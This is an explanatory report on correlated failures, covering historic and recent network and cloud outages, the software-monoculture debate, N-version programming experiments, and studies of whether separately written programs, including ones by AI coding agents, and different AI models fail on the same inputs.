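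Estimates of how many calls the outage blocked range from 50 million to 75 million. Burke gives 50 million, as did the news agency UPI at the time, according to BTW Media. Sterling gives about 70 million in *Crashing The System*, and bad.technology gives 75 million. If AT&T's figures are right, the two higher estimates are wrong, because only 65 million calls failed during the whole day, including those that met ordinary busy signals.

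AT&T's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many calls failed during the outage. The network completed 35 million calls during those nine hours and 48 million in the rest of the day. If about three-quarters of calls succeeded outside the outage, as usual, callers made about 64 million attempts in those hours. That leaves about 84 million of the day's roughly 148 million attempts during the outage, of which about 49 million failed. So 50 million is a good estimate of failed attempts, though many were repeated attempts by the same people, and some would have met a busy signal on any day.

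Burke puts AT&T's loss at more than $60 million in unconnected calls. AT&T does not appear to have confirmed any figure, and this one seems high. It comes to about $1.20 for each of 50 million failed attempts, as if none of those callers got through later. Businesses also reported tens of millions of dollars in missed sales, according to Sims. One telemarketing company in Omaha sent about 800 people home early and estimated its own loss at $65,000 to $75,000. AT&T said it was not liable for such losses, but it planned a day of discounted calls and paid some business customers $20 or $50 for each toll-free line that had been out of service.

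AT&T customers could still make calls through its rivals MCI and Sprint by dialling a five-digit code before the number. Both companies used the same new kind of signalling as AT&T but had no trouble with it. Many people did not know about the codes, and AT&T's operators at first refused to tell them, which Allen later admitted had made things worse. The Pacific Stock Exchange had designed its trading network to switch to another carrier if one failed, and it reported very little interruption. A business asked AT&T during the outage to move its toll-free number to a competitor, but the engineers could not make the connection.

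The crash affected unusually many customers, even for a software failure. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey by the auditors of the US Congress, counted 1,006 sizeable telephone outages in 1990 and 1991. Software problems caused a fifth of the outages but affected 37 million of the 69 million customers who lost service, and one software failure in 1990 affected 21.7 million. The survey does not name the company, but the date, cause and size all fit AT&T's crash. Cable cuts caused almost as many outages as software did but affected only 6.4 million customers, because cutting one cable does not make others fail.

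## Has the same kind of failure happened since?

Similar failures have happened since, and several operators have published detailed accounts. This section covers cases from 1991 to October 2026, chosen because they resemble the crashes of 1980 and 1990, so they do not indicate how often such failures occur.

Machines on the ARPANET and in AT&T's network passed the fault to one another. In most of the recent cases, the operator instead unknowingly sent it to every machine through its own update system.

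### One wrong character in a telephone patch

In June and July 1991, local telephone service failed in several American cities where the telephone companies all used signalling computers made by DSC Communications of Texas. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) reports the findings of an inquiry by DSC and Bell Communications Research. On 26 June, 5 million customers in and around Washington lost service for eight hours, and 3 million in Los Angeles lost it for three hours. On 1 July, a million customers in Pittsburgh lost service for six hours, and 2.4 million in San Francisco lost it for four minutes. Pittsburgh lost service again the next day, so the total of 12 million counts its customers twice.

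The inquiry found that a DSC programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a patch, a short correction to an existing program. Frank Perpiglia, a DSC vice president, told Congress that July that three binary digits were wrong among millions of correct ones, according to a Washington Post article that Zubairi reprints in *To Test or Not to Test the Software*. This fits the inquiry's finding if the 6 and the D were hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then A to F, because 6 (0110) and D (1101) differ in three binary digits. DSC normally tested changes for four months, but it skipped the testing this time because the change was so small. It had sent the change to five of the seven regional telephone companies.

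DSC's computers could normally route calls around a minor fault, such as a broken circuit board. With the faulty patch, they responded to such a fault by sending floods of erroneous internal messages, which crowded out the messages that set up calls. An ordinary event could therefore trigger a failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Service Disrupted by Overload* reports that the trouble around Washington began in Baltimore, during a routine equipment change.

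The shared patch explains why all these networks could fail, but not why two of them failed on the same day. Telephone executives could not explain the timing either.

DSC sent about half a dozen engineers to each affected area, while 200 more searched for the fault at its headquarters. By 4 July they had narrowed it down to 200 lines of software, which they had to read by eye. The search might have started earlier. Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms’ Failure to Share Information* reports that key staff at Bell Atlantic, the company serving Washington, did not know that Los Angeles had already had an outage on 10 June. The Federal Communications Commission concluded that the companies could have avoided or at least reduced the later outages by sharing what they knew.

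### Bad information that servers passed on

Amazon's S3 service stores files for other companies' websites and programs. At 8:40 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday 20 July 2008, error rates began to climb in all its data centres, and ten minutes later very few requests were succeeding. The service returned to normal at 4:58 p.m.

S3's servers constantly exchanged information about which of them were working, so they could route requests around a failed server. Engineers call this method gossip, because the information spreads from server to server like a rumour. When one server contacted another about a customer's request, the two exchanged this information before handling the request.

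Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) traces the outage to a handful of these messages, each with a single wrong bit. The servers could still read the messages, but the information in them was false. Amazon used checksums to protect customers' files but not this internal information, so the servers accepted the false messages and spread them. Soon many servers were spending almost all their time exchanging messages, and many others failed while doing so.

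This is very close to what happened on the ARPANET, where the checksums also missed some of the data and handling updates also left too little capacity for users. Amazon did not say how the bits had changed, or whether its messages outranked one another in a cycle as the three ARPANET routing updates had. But the failure appears to have sustained itself. Reducing the load had ended AT&T's outage in 1990, but when Amazon's engineers did the same in several stages, it made no difference.

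At 10:32 a.m. they decided to stop the whole system at once. They cut all communication between the servers, cleared the stored information and started again. They could do this because one company controlled every server, whereas nobody could stop the whole ARPANET at once. Stopping the system took about half an hour, and restoring communication between the servers took more than three hours after that. The European servers came back first because there were fewer of them.

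Amazon afterwards sped up full restarts, reduced gossip about failed servers and added checksums to the messages. It also began to monitor the volume of gossip between its servers, a measure similar to the alarm Rosen had proposed for the ARPANET.

Such an alarm is hard to design, as AT&T had found ten years earlier. In April 1998, during a software upgrade, one switch in AT&T's data network sent a wave of false messages to the other 145 and overloaded them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). AT&T had monitoring software that could have cut the switch off. IEEE's *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network* explains that the software did not identify the messages as false because switches often send many administrative messages when one of them returns to service.

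### A valid route that broke connections

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, so nobody can restart all of it the way Amazon restarted S3. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes, which show the addresses each network can reach. A route can carry extra information called attributes. A router that does not recognise an attribute should pass it on unchanged if the sender has marked it as "transitive". This lets some networks use a new feature before the others support it.

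On 27 August 2010, RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, tested such a feature for researchers at Duke University who were designing a more secure version of BGP. As Romijn describes in *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, RIPE NCC announced one route with a 3,000-byte attribute that complied with the rules but had never been used on the internet before. Some Cisco routers did not recognise the attribute and, because of a bug, damaged the route as they passed it on. Neighbouring routers detected the damage and closed the connection. Tenable's *CVE-2010-3035* identifies the faulty software as Cisco's IOS XR, versions 3.4.0 to 3.9.1.

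When a router closes a BGP connection, it stops using every route it learned through that connection, including the good ones. The rate of routing changes rose to as much as 20 times its usual level. At the peak, 1.4% of the internet's address blocks, or almost 4,500, were unstable, and about 0.5% became completely unreachable. RIPE NCC ended the announcement after 27 minutes, as it had planned, and learned of the trouble only afterwards. The disruption lasted about half an hour, and Cisco issued a warning the same day.

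The routers that closed the connections were correctly following BGP's rules at the time, which required them to do so. The rule was reasonable, since a neighbour that sent damaged data might be sending more. But Romijn's percentages imply that the internet then had about 320,000 address blocks, and the Cisco routers had damaged the route to only one of them. Closing the connections was meant to contain the fault but made it larger, as had happened in AT&T's network.

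The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, changed this rule in 2015. Under its RFC 7606, a router that receives a damaged attribute usually discards the affected route and keeps the connection open. It still closes the connection if the damage prevents it from telling which routes the message concerns. The new rule can cut off a network, because the discarded route may have been the only way to reach it. But in a case like that of 2010, it would cut off one small network and leave the other routes in use.

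As precautions, RIPE NCC had reviewed the Duke researchers' changes to its routing program and sent the announcement through a second copy of that program to catch any violation of the protocol. This did not expose the problem because the announcement followed the protocol and neither copy contained Cisco's bug.

### Data that reached every machine at once

Three later outages began when a company sent out a small amount of data that its own software could not handle. Each company had a good reason for sending the data everywhere within seconds or minutes. CrowdStrike wanted to detect new kinds of attack quickly, Google needed its records to agree across the world, and Cloudflare had to keep up with changing automated traffic.

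CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty data file made Falcon crash millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

The file contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st place in a rule contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon then did not try to read the missing item. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard there, as did the first rules it sent to customers, which worked normally in March and April.

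One of the new rules on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st place. Falcon tried to read an item beyond the end of its list, and because part of Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike used a program to check such files before release, but this program was also written to expect 21 items from Falcon, so the file passed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not repair the others. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a crashed computer could crash again before fetching the corrected file, and in many cases somebody had to delete the faulty one by hand. The number of Windows machines running Falcon did not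 return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the data files. The company began releasing those in stages after the crash.

**Google Cloud, June 2025.** Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its usage limits. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by Google's customer Ventrata, reposts Google's full report on how this program failed.

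On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of limit. It released the code region by region without problems, but the code had not run anywhere because it needed a new policy record to trigger it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy record with some fields mistakenly left blank. Google's database copied the record around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed when it reached a blank where it needed a value, then restarted and crashed again.

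Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new code everywhere, using a switch they had built into it. The smaller regions then recovered. In some of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for random and increasing times before trying again. Its engineers had to hold back the restarts, and one region needed up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some products took longer, and CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives the official end of the incident as 6:18 p.m.

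Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

**Cloudflare, November 2025.** Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses. Cloudflare generates a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers.

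On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. According to Cloudflare (2025), a query that had returned each feature once began returning duplicates as well. The servers had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200, and the program that handles customers' traffic stopped with an error instead of rejecting the file.

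The engineers were changing the database gradually, which made the fault harder to recognise. At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the servers might receive a good file one time and a bad one five minutes later. The network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down, and the engineers suspected an attack.

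The errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare stopped sending out new files at 14:24. By 14:30 it had sent an earlier, working file to every server and most traffic was flowing again, but the remaining services did not recover until 17:06. For part of this time most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on a service that had failed. Logins became unreliable again after the repair, when a backlog of attempts overloaded the system.

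The outage disrupted ChatGPT, among other services, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025*. The fault was in the connection between the chatbot and its users, so a chatbot with a different model would have been just as hard to reach through Cloudflare.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic program at the time, and the bad file affected both. The new version returned error messages. The old one kept working but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away many real people.

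### Two controllers with the same mistake

A partly similar failure happened on the morning of 20 October 2026, when a data centre in Google Cloud's London region lost power and its backup generators did not start.

The building normally had two mains feeds, A and B, but staff had disconnected feed B for repairs after a routine generator test revealed problems. Then a fault in an underground cable cut off feed A. Batteries could power the building for about five minutes, during which an electronic controller should have started the generators. A standby controller was meant to take over if the first one failed.

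Google Cloud (2026) explains that both controllers ran identical logic and used the same sensors. These measured the voltage on feed B before the open circuit breaker, where the line was still live. Both controllers therefore registered a healthy supply and did not start the generators, although no power was reaching the building. When staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, the same reading blocked the command. The batteries ran out before staff could make the switch another way.

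Much of the building's work then moved automatically to Google's neighbouring data centres, and the sudden extra load caused delays and errors there too. Customers had trouble for a little over six hours.

The standby controller did not help, just as the second signalling processor in each of AT&T's switches had not helped in 1990. But the mistake directly affected only one site, because it had no way to spread between buildings. Google planned to check the controllers at similar sites around the world.

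### How the cases compare

The table compares the main cases by four properties of the crashes of 1980 and 1990.

| Case | Identical code everywhere | Fast channel to every machine | Trigger passed the checks | Failure hampered its own repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Yes | Yes, flooding | Yes, each update was legal | Yes, repairs had to cross the failing network |
| AT&T, 1990 | Yes | Yes, signalling links | Yes, the calls were ordinary | Yes, restarts caused new failures |
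| Local telephones, 1991 | In five of seven regional companies | Only within each network | Yes, minor faults were routine | No sign of it |
| Amazon S3, 2008 | Apparently | Yes, gossip | Yes, the false messages were readable | Yes, only a full restart worked |
| Internet routing, 2010 | No, only some Cisco routers had the bug | Yes, BGP | Yes, the attribute was valid | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | On Windows | Yes, file updates | Yes, the checker had the same wrong assumption | Yes, crashed computers could not fetch the correction |
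| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Yes | Yes, database copying | Yes, the blank fields went through | Partly, restarts overloaded the database |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Two versions, both affected | Yes, file updates | Yes, nothing rejected the long file | Partly, customers could not log in |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | In both controllers | No, one building | Yes, the line really was live | Yes, the same reading blocked remote switching |

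The trigger passed the checks in every row, but this is partly due to how the cases were selected. If a check stops a bad file, there is no outage and usually no public report, so the table cannot show how well such checks work in general.

Amazon and Cloudflare had both trusted data because it came from their own systems. Amazon protected its customers' files better than its own internal messages, and Cloudflare afterwards promised to check its own files as strictly as those from users. CrowdStrike did check its file, but against the same mistaken definition that had produced it. Google released its new code in stages, but the code did not run during the release, so the release did not test what the code would do when it ran.

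Less uniform software limited the damage more in some cases than in others. The 2010 disruption affected a small part of the internet because only some routers had the bug. Running a second version of its software protected Cloudflare less, because both versions read the same file and neither could handle it.

The ARPANET crash, the AT&T crash and the S3 outage were all cascades that began with a shared defect, since in each the machines made one another fail. The 2010 disruption was a shorter cascade, in which some routers damaged a route and their neighbours reacted. In 1991 the shared patch was the common cause of failures in different cities, while floods of messages did the damage within each network.

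CrowdStrike's crash was almost purely a common-cause failure. No computer made another crash, and one that was switched off during those 78 minutes was safe even if every other machine in the office failed. Google's June 2025 outage and Cloudflare's also began as common-cause failures, but the rush to restart or log in then caused further overloads. The London failure began with a shared mistake in two controllers and became a cascade when the displaced work overloaded the neighbouring data centres.

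An operator has more control when the fault spreads through its own update channel. Cloudflare could stop sending bad files as soon as it knew they were the cause, whereas BBN had to patch the ARPANET's switches one by one to stop them passing on the bad updates. The operator can also send updates out more slowly from the start, as CrowdStrike and Google both promised to do. But once a bad file has reached every machine, withdrawing it does not repair them. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after just over an hour, but its customers were still restoring computers days later.

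## Would more varied software have prevented these failures?

More varied software would probably have limited AT&T's crash, but it would have done little for the ARPANET. AT&T's defect was in one program, so a switch with separately written code would have kept working when two calls arrived close together, unless its programmers had made a similar mistake. The ARPANET's defect was in the rule for deciding which of two routing updates was newer. IMPs running a separately written program that followed this rule correctly would also have accepted updates 8, 40 and 44 in an endless cycle.

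BBN could not simply have given different IMPs different rules, because routing depends on the machines agreeing about which update is current. Two IMPs with different maps may send a packet back and forth. Schneider (2008) argues more generally in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that a successful standard is a form of monoculture, because every program that implements it shares its weaknesses.

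Different code in some of AT&T's switches could have been enough to stop the failures from spreading. In the simple epidemic model of the crash, a recovering switch that sent one message a second to each neighbour caused an average of about 1.1 new resets. If one switch in eight had run a program without the defect, that average would have fallen just below one and the failures would have died out. At two messages a second, about 56% of the switches would have needed the other program. AT&T could also have put different code on the backup signalling processor in each switch, so that the backup would not fail for the same reason as the main processor.

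### The dispute over software monoculture

The best-known argument about software variety concerns deliberate attacks. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an association of computer and communications companies, argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. If most computers run the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against most of them. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) compared such uniformity to farming a single crop, which takes ever more energy and fertiliser to sustain, but conceded that diversity also has drawbacks.

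Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later thought that the monoculture argument gave this drawback too little weight. His essay *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know each less well. He also doubted that a realistic amount of variety would help much. South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, but a company might at best run two operating systems, which he thought was little better than running one.

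That objection is stronger for attacks than for accidents. An attacker can look for a flaw in each of two systems and use both, but a badly timed pair of telephone calls stops only the switches that have that defect. A second program on some of AT&T's switches could therefore have made the outage much smaller.

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the risks, and Schneider's report on the workshop sorts attacks into three kinds.

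| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of making the software more varied |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how somebody set up a machine | Harmful, because there are more setups to get right |
| Technology | Errors in the program itself | Helpful, because one error no longer opens every machine |
| Trust | The access that machines in a group give one another | Harmful, because the attacker can enter through whichever machine is weakest |

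The workshop participants advised going ahead with the uniform desktops because they believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness. The advice depends on this belief, which they had no data to confirm. They also recommended automated diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without changing what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, could vary where the operating system kept things in memory. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended this combination and called the usual view of monocultures misleading.

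Automated diversity would not have prevented the network crashes. It defends against attacks that rely on knowing where something is in memory, usually by making the program crash instead of letting the attacker take it over. That helps protect secrets, but it is of little use when the danger is that everything crashes. Rearranging an IMP's memory would have left the comparison rule unchanged. In AT&T's switches, it might have changed which data the faulty program overwrote, but the processor would probably still have detected the damage and shut itself down.

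The workshop set aside the everyday advantages of uniform software, which include easier administration and less retraining when people change jobs. Repairs are easier too, as BBN found when one patch was enough for every IMP. An operator with two programs has to maintain and patch both, and has to deal with two sets of defects.

In return, the operator is much less likely to lose the whole network at once, as with the ten services that did not share a model. How much less likely depends on whether the two programs actually fail independently.

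### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Engineers tried to make software failures independent through N-version programming, which researchers proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and a voter takes the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, any given pair fails together on only one input in a million.

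Some safety systems use just two versions of a program and stop if the two versions disagree. The Airbus A310 did this for its slats and flaps, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without the automatic system. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. Because the promised gains from using multiple versions were so large, one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

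Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why we shouldn't expect separately written versions of a program to fail independently. Let q(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if we choose the version at random from all those that programmers might write. Some inputs are harder than others, so q varies. We now choose two versions separately and give both the same random input.

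1. On a particular input x, both versions fail with probability q(x) × q(x), or q(x)².
2. Over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, the probability that both fail is the average of q², written E[q²].
3. The variance of q, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is defined as E[q²] − (E[q])².
4. Rearranging this gives:

P(both fail) = (E[q])² + Var(q)

Assuming independence gives only (E[q])², the square of the average failure rate, and leaves out the extra risk, which is the variance. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. The extra risk can arise even if the programmers never copied one another or attended the same classes, because one version's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other version failed too.

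For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with q = 0.5, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.005² = 0.000025. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, 100 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the variance of q, 0.002475.

In the table, the average failure rate stays at 0.5%, and only the way that risk is spread over the inputs changes. A three-version vote fails if at least two versions are wrong.

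| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | One version fails | Two versions both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all equally hard) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

In the third row, voting doesn't help, because a majority of three versions is wrong on a hard input as often as a single version is. In the last row, voting makes errors more likely, because most programmers make the mistake and their versions outvote the correct ones.

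This qualifies the hopeful answer about AT&T. If engineers tend to neglect error recovery, as Chow believed, then two calls arriving just after a neighbouring switch restarted were probably a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. A second program would also have been more likely to fail on that input than its overall quality suggested.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, q₁(x) or q₂(x), and the formula becomes:

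P(both fail) = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

The covariance measures whether versions built by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if versions built by one method failed only on a certain 1% of inputs, and versions built by the other failed only on a separate 1%, they would never fail together.

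Separately written programs can have particular faults that never make them fail on the same input. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. A fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1, and a fault in a similar function of another could only produce a wrong 0, so at least one of the two had to be right for any input. Nobody had planned such favourable pairs, though, and other pairs of faults in the same experiment coincided far more often than chance would predict.

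The same formula applies when one program checks another's work. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses one function for the chance that an AI model (the builder) writes a flaw and the other for the chance that the model checking its work (the checker) misses it. If the builder and checker are the same model, or have similar training, the checker may tend to miss the flaws the builder tends to write. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources.

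### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

The main experimental test came a year after Eckhardt and Lee's paper. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write their own version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. The program used simulated radar readings to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. It had to check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

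The students worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. They were not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a reference program.

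Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones were subtler than the rest. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but not when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so local teaching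 does not explain them.

Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may be partly responsible for shared failures, because it removes odd mistakes and leaves those that come from common misunderstandings. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy. One complaint was that the programmers were students. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs in the experiment.

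Bishop raises a better objection, which is that the launch problem itself hides errors. The program combines many conditions with "or", so if one condition is wrongly false but another is true, the result is still correct and nobody sees the error. Errors in different programs therefore tend to become visible on the same inputs, even if the mistakes are unrelated. Bishop reports that this masking could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and calls the launch problem something of a worst case. The effect could be large enough to explain the tenfold excess in 1986, although the programs did also share mistakes.

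Knight and Leveson's result applied to one problem, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. They thought that designers of systems on which lives depend should wait for more evidence before relying on it.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used five agent systems and 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each agent received the original specification, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

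Of the resulting 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Most of the others produced no usable program. The 48 programs then ran on a million inputs, and 27 never failed. The 48 averaged 387 failures each, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. The Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than in 1986, so this result does not show that AI agents write more reliable code than people.

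Two or more AI programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The usual cause was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that encloses them.

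Changing the language or the agent system did not reliably change the mistake. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. For two of the 15 conditions, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, but the circle mistake looks more like an error in geometry. A clearer specification would remove an ambiguity but might not stop programmers, human or artificial, from taking the same tempting shortcut.

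The experiment used one problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The problem has also been public for 40 years, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it. Researchers have other measurements of whether different AI models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs, with each group taking a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group on 419. The vote was never wrong in 11,844 groups (68%), while 56% of the single programs were never wrong.

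The counts also show why the gain was not larger. The vote went wrong at least once in 5,452 groups. That is exactly the number expected if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on ten other inputs. Two or more of the 18 appear together in 5,406 groups, and the other two appear together in 46.

On this reading, about 157 of the average program's 387 failures were on the 419 shared inputs. Nearly all of the other 230 were on inputs where no other program failed, and most of them came from one very bad program. Voting eliminated almost all of those 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. Eighteen programs out of 48 is a failure rate of 0.375 on the shared inputs, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model a vote of three does little when the rate is that high.

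If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs out of the million, an improvement of more than a thousandfold. The actual improvement was threefold. Earlier experiments with human programmers had similar results. Bishop reports that in a NASA study of 20 programs, a group of three failed about four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, the programs were better and shared fewer faults, and the improvement was about thirteenfold.

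The money spent to achieve these gains could instead pay for more testing of one good program. Bishop considers this alternative and notes that the comparison depends on how good the programs already are. If a single version has a 50% chance of containing no faults, and all faulty versions contain the same fault, voting among three versions offers no advantage. If the chance is 90%, voting cuts the risk by a factor of about three, and at 99% by a factor of about 30. Diversity therefore can't replace careful programming, because it helps little when each version is likely to be faulty.

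In the 2026 experiment, choosing the right supplier would also have worked better than voting, because all 11 of the OpenAI Codex agent's programs that passed the 200 tests had perfect records. But nobody could have identified the right supplier from those tests, because every other program in the experiment had also passed 200.

Voting can also be difficult because two correct programs may reach different but acceptable decisions. For example, a signalling system may stop either of two trains to let the other pass, but all its versions must choose the same one. Bishop describes how designers add points where the versions must agree before continuing, and warns that these points may make the versions more alike.

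A developer can also use the extra versions to find faults before release, by running them on the same inputs and examining every disagreement. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, this found 31 of 33 faults. It might have worked well on the AI programs too. If 18 of the 48 shared the circle mistake, both programs would have it in only 14% of possible pairs. In nearly half of the pairs, just one program would have it, so comparing the two would expose the mistake. A majority vote among three programs would go wrong in 31% of the possible groups of three.

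Comparing two programs while they run gives the same warning, but the system then needs a safe way to respond. The railway could turn its signals red, but a telephone switch that stops whenever its two programs disagree causes an outage. If the same input reaches every switch, they may all stop together.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using varied versions of a program is more reliable than using one, but no agreement on how much more. Engineers cannot calculate the gain by multiplying the versions' separate failure rates. They have to measure how often the versions fail together, which can take a great many tests when the programs are very reliable. Knight and Leveson needed a million inputs, which they estimated to be equivalent to about 20 years of normal operation.

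## Do different AI models fail on the same inputs?

Different AI models make many of the same mistakes, and the more accurate models seem to share more of them. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the models picked up the same weaknesses in training or because some questions are hard for any model. The coding agents used to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment shared a mistake in geometry, but they all worked on one problem. Other studies have compared hundreds of models on thousands of questions.

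### Services that run the same weights

Two services that run the same weights will usually fail on the same inputs, although random word choice and different standing instructions can make their answers differ. Randomness makes their answers differ only on inputs where the model is unsure. Suppose the model gets an input wrong with probability q each time it answers. Two services with the same instructions will then both get it wrong with probability q². If q is 5%, both fail 0.25% of the time, so a second answer would nearly always expose the mistake. If q is 95%, both fail 90% of the time.

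Making a model choose its words more randomly may not do much to vary its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) cites earlier research which found that programs written by a single model varied less than the code it was trained on, and that neither more randomness nor different prompts fixed this. That research did not measure errors, however, so services that give the same model very different instructions might still make different errors.

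### How often different models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that rank AI models by their scores on multiple-choice exams. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, if models chose at random | Same wrong option, measured |
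|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford University | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face, for models anyone can download | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

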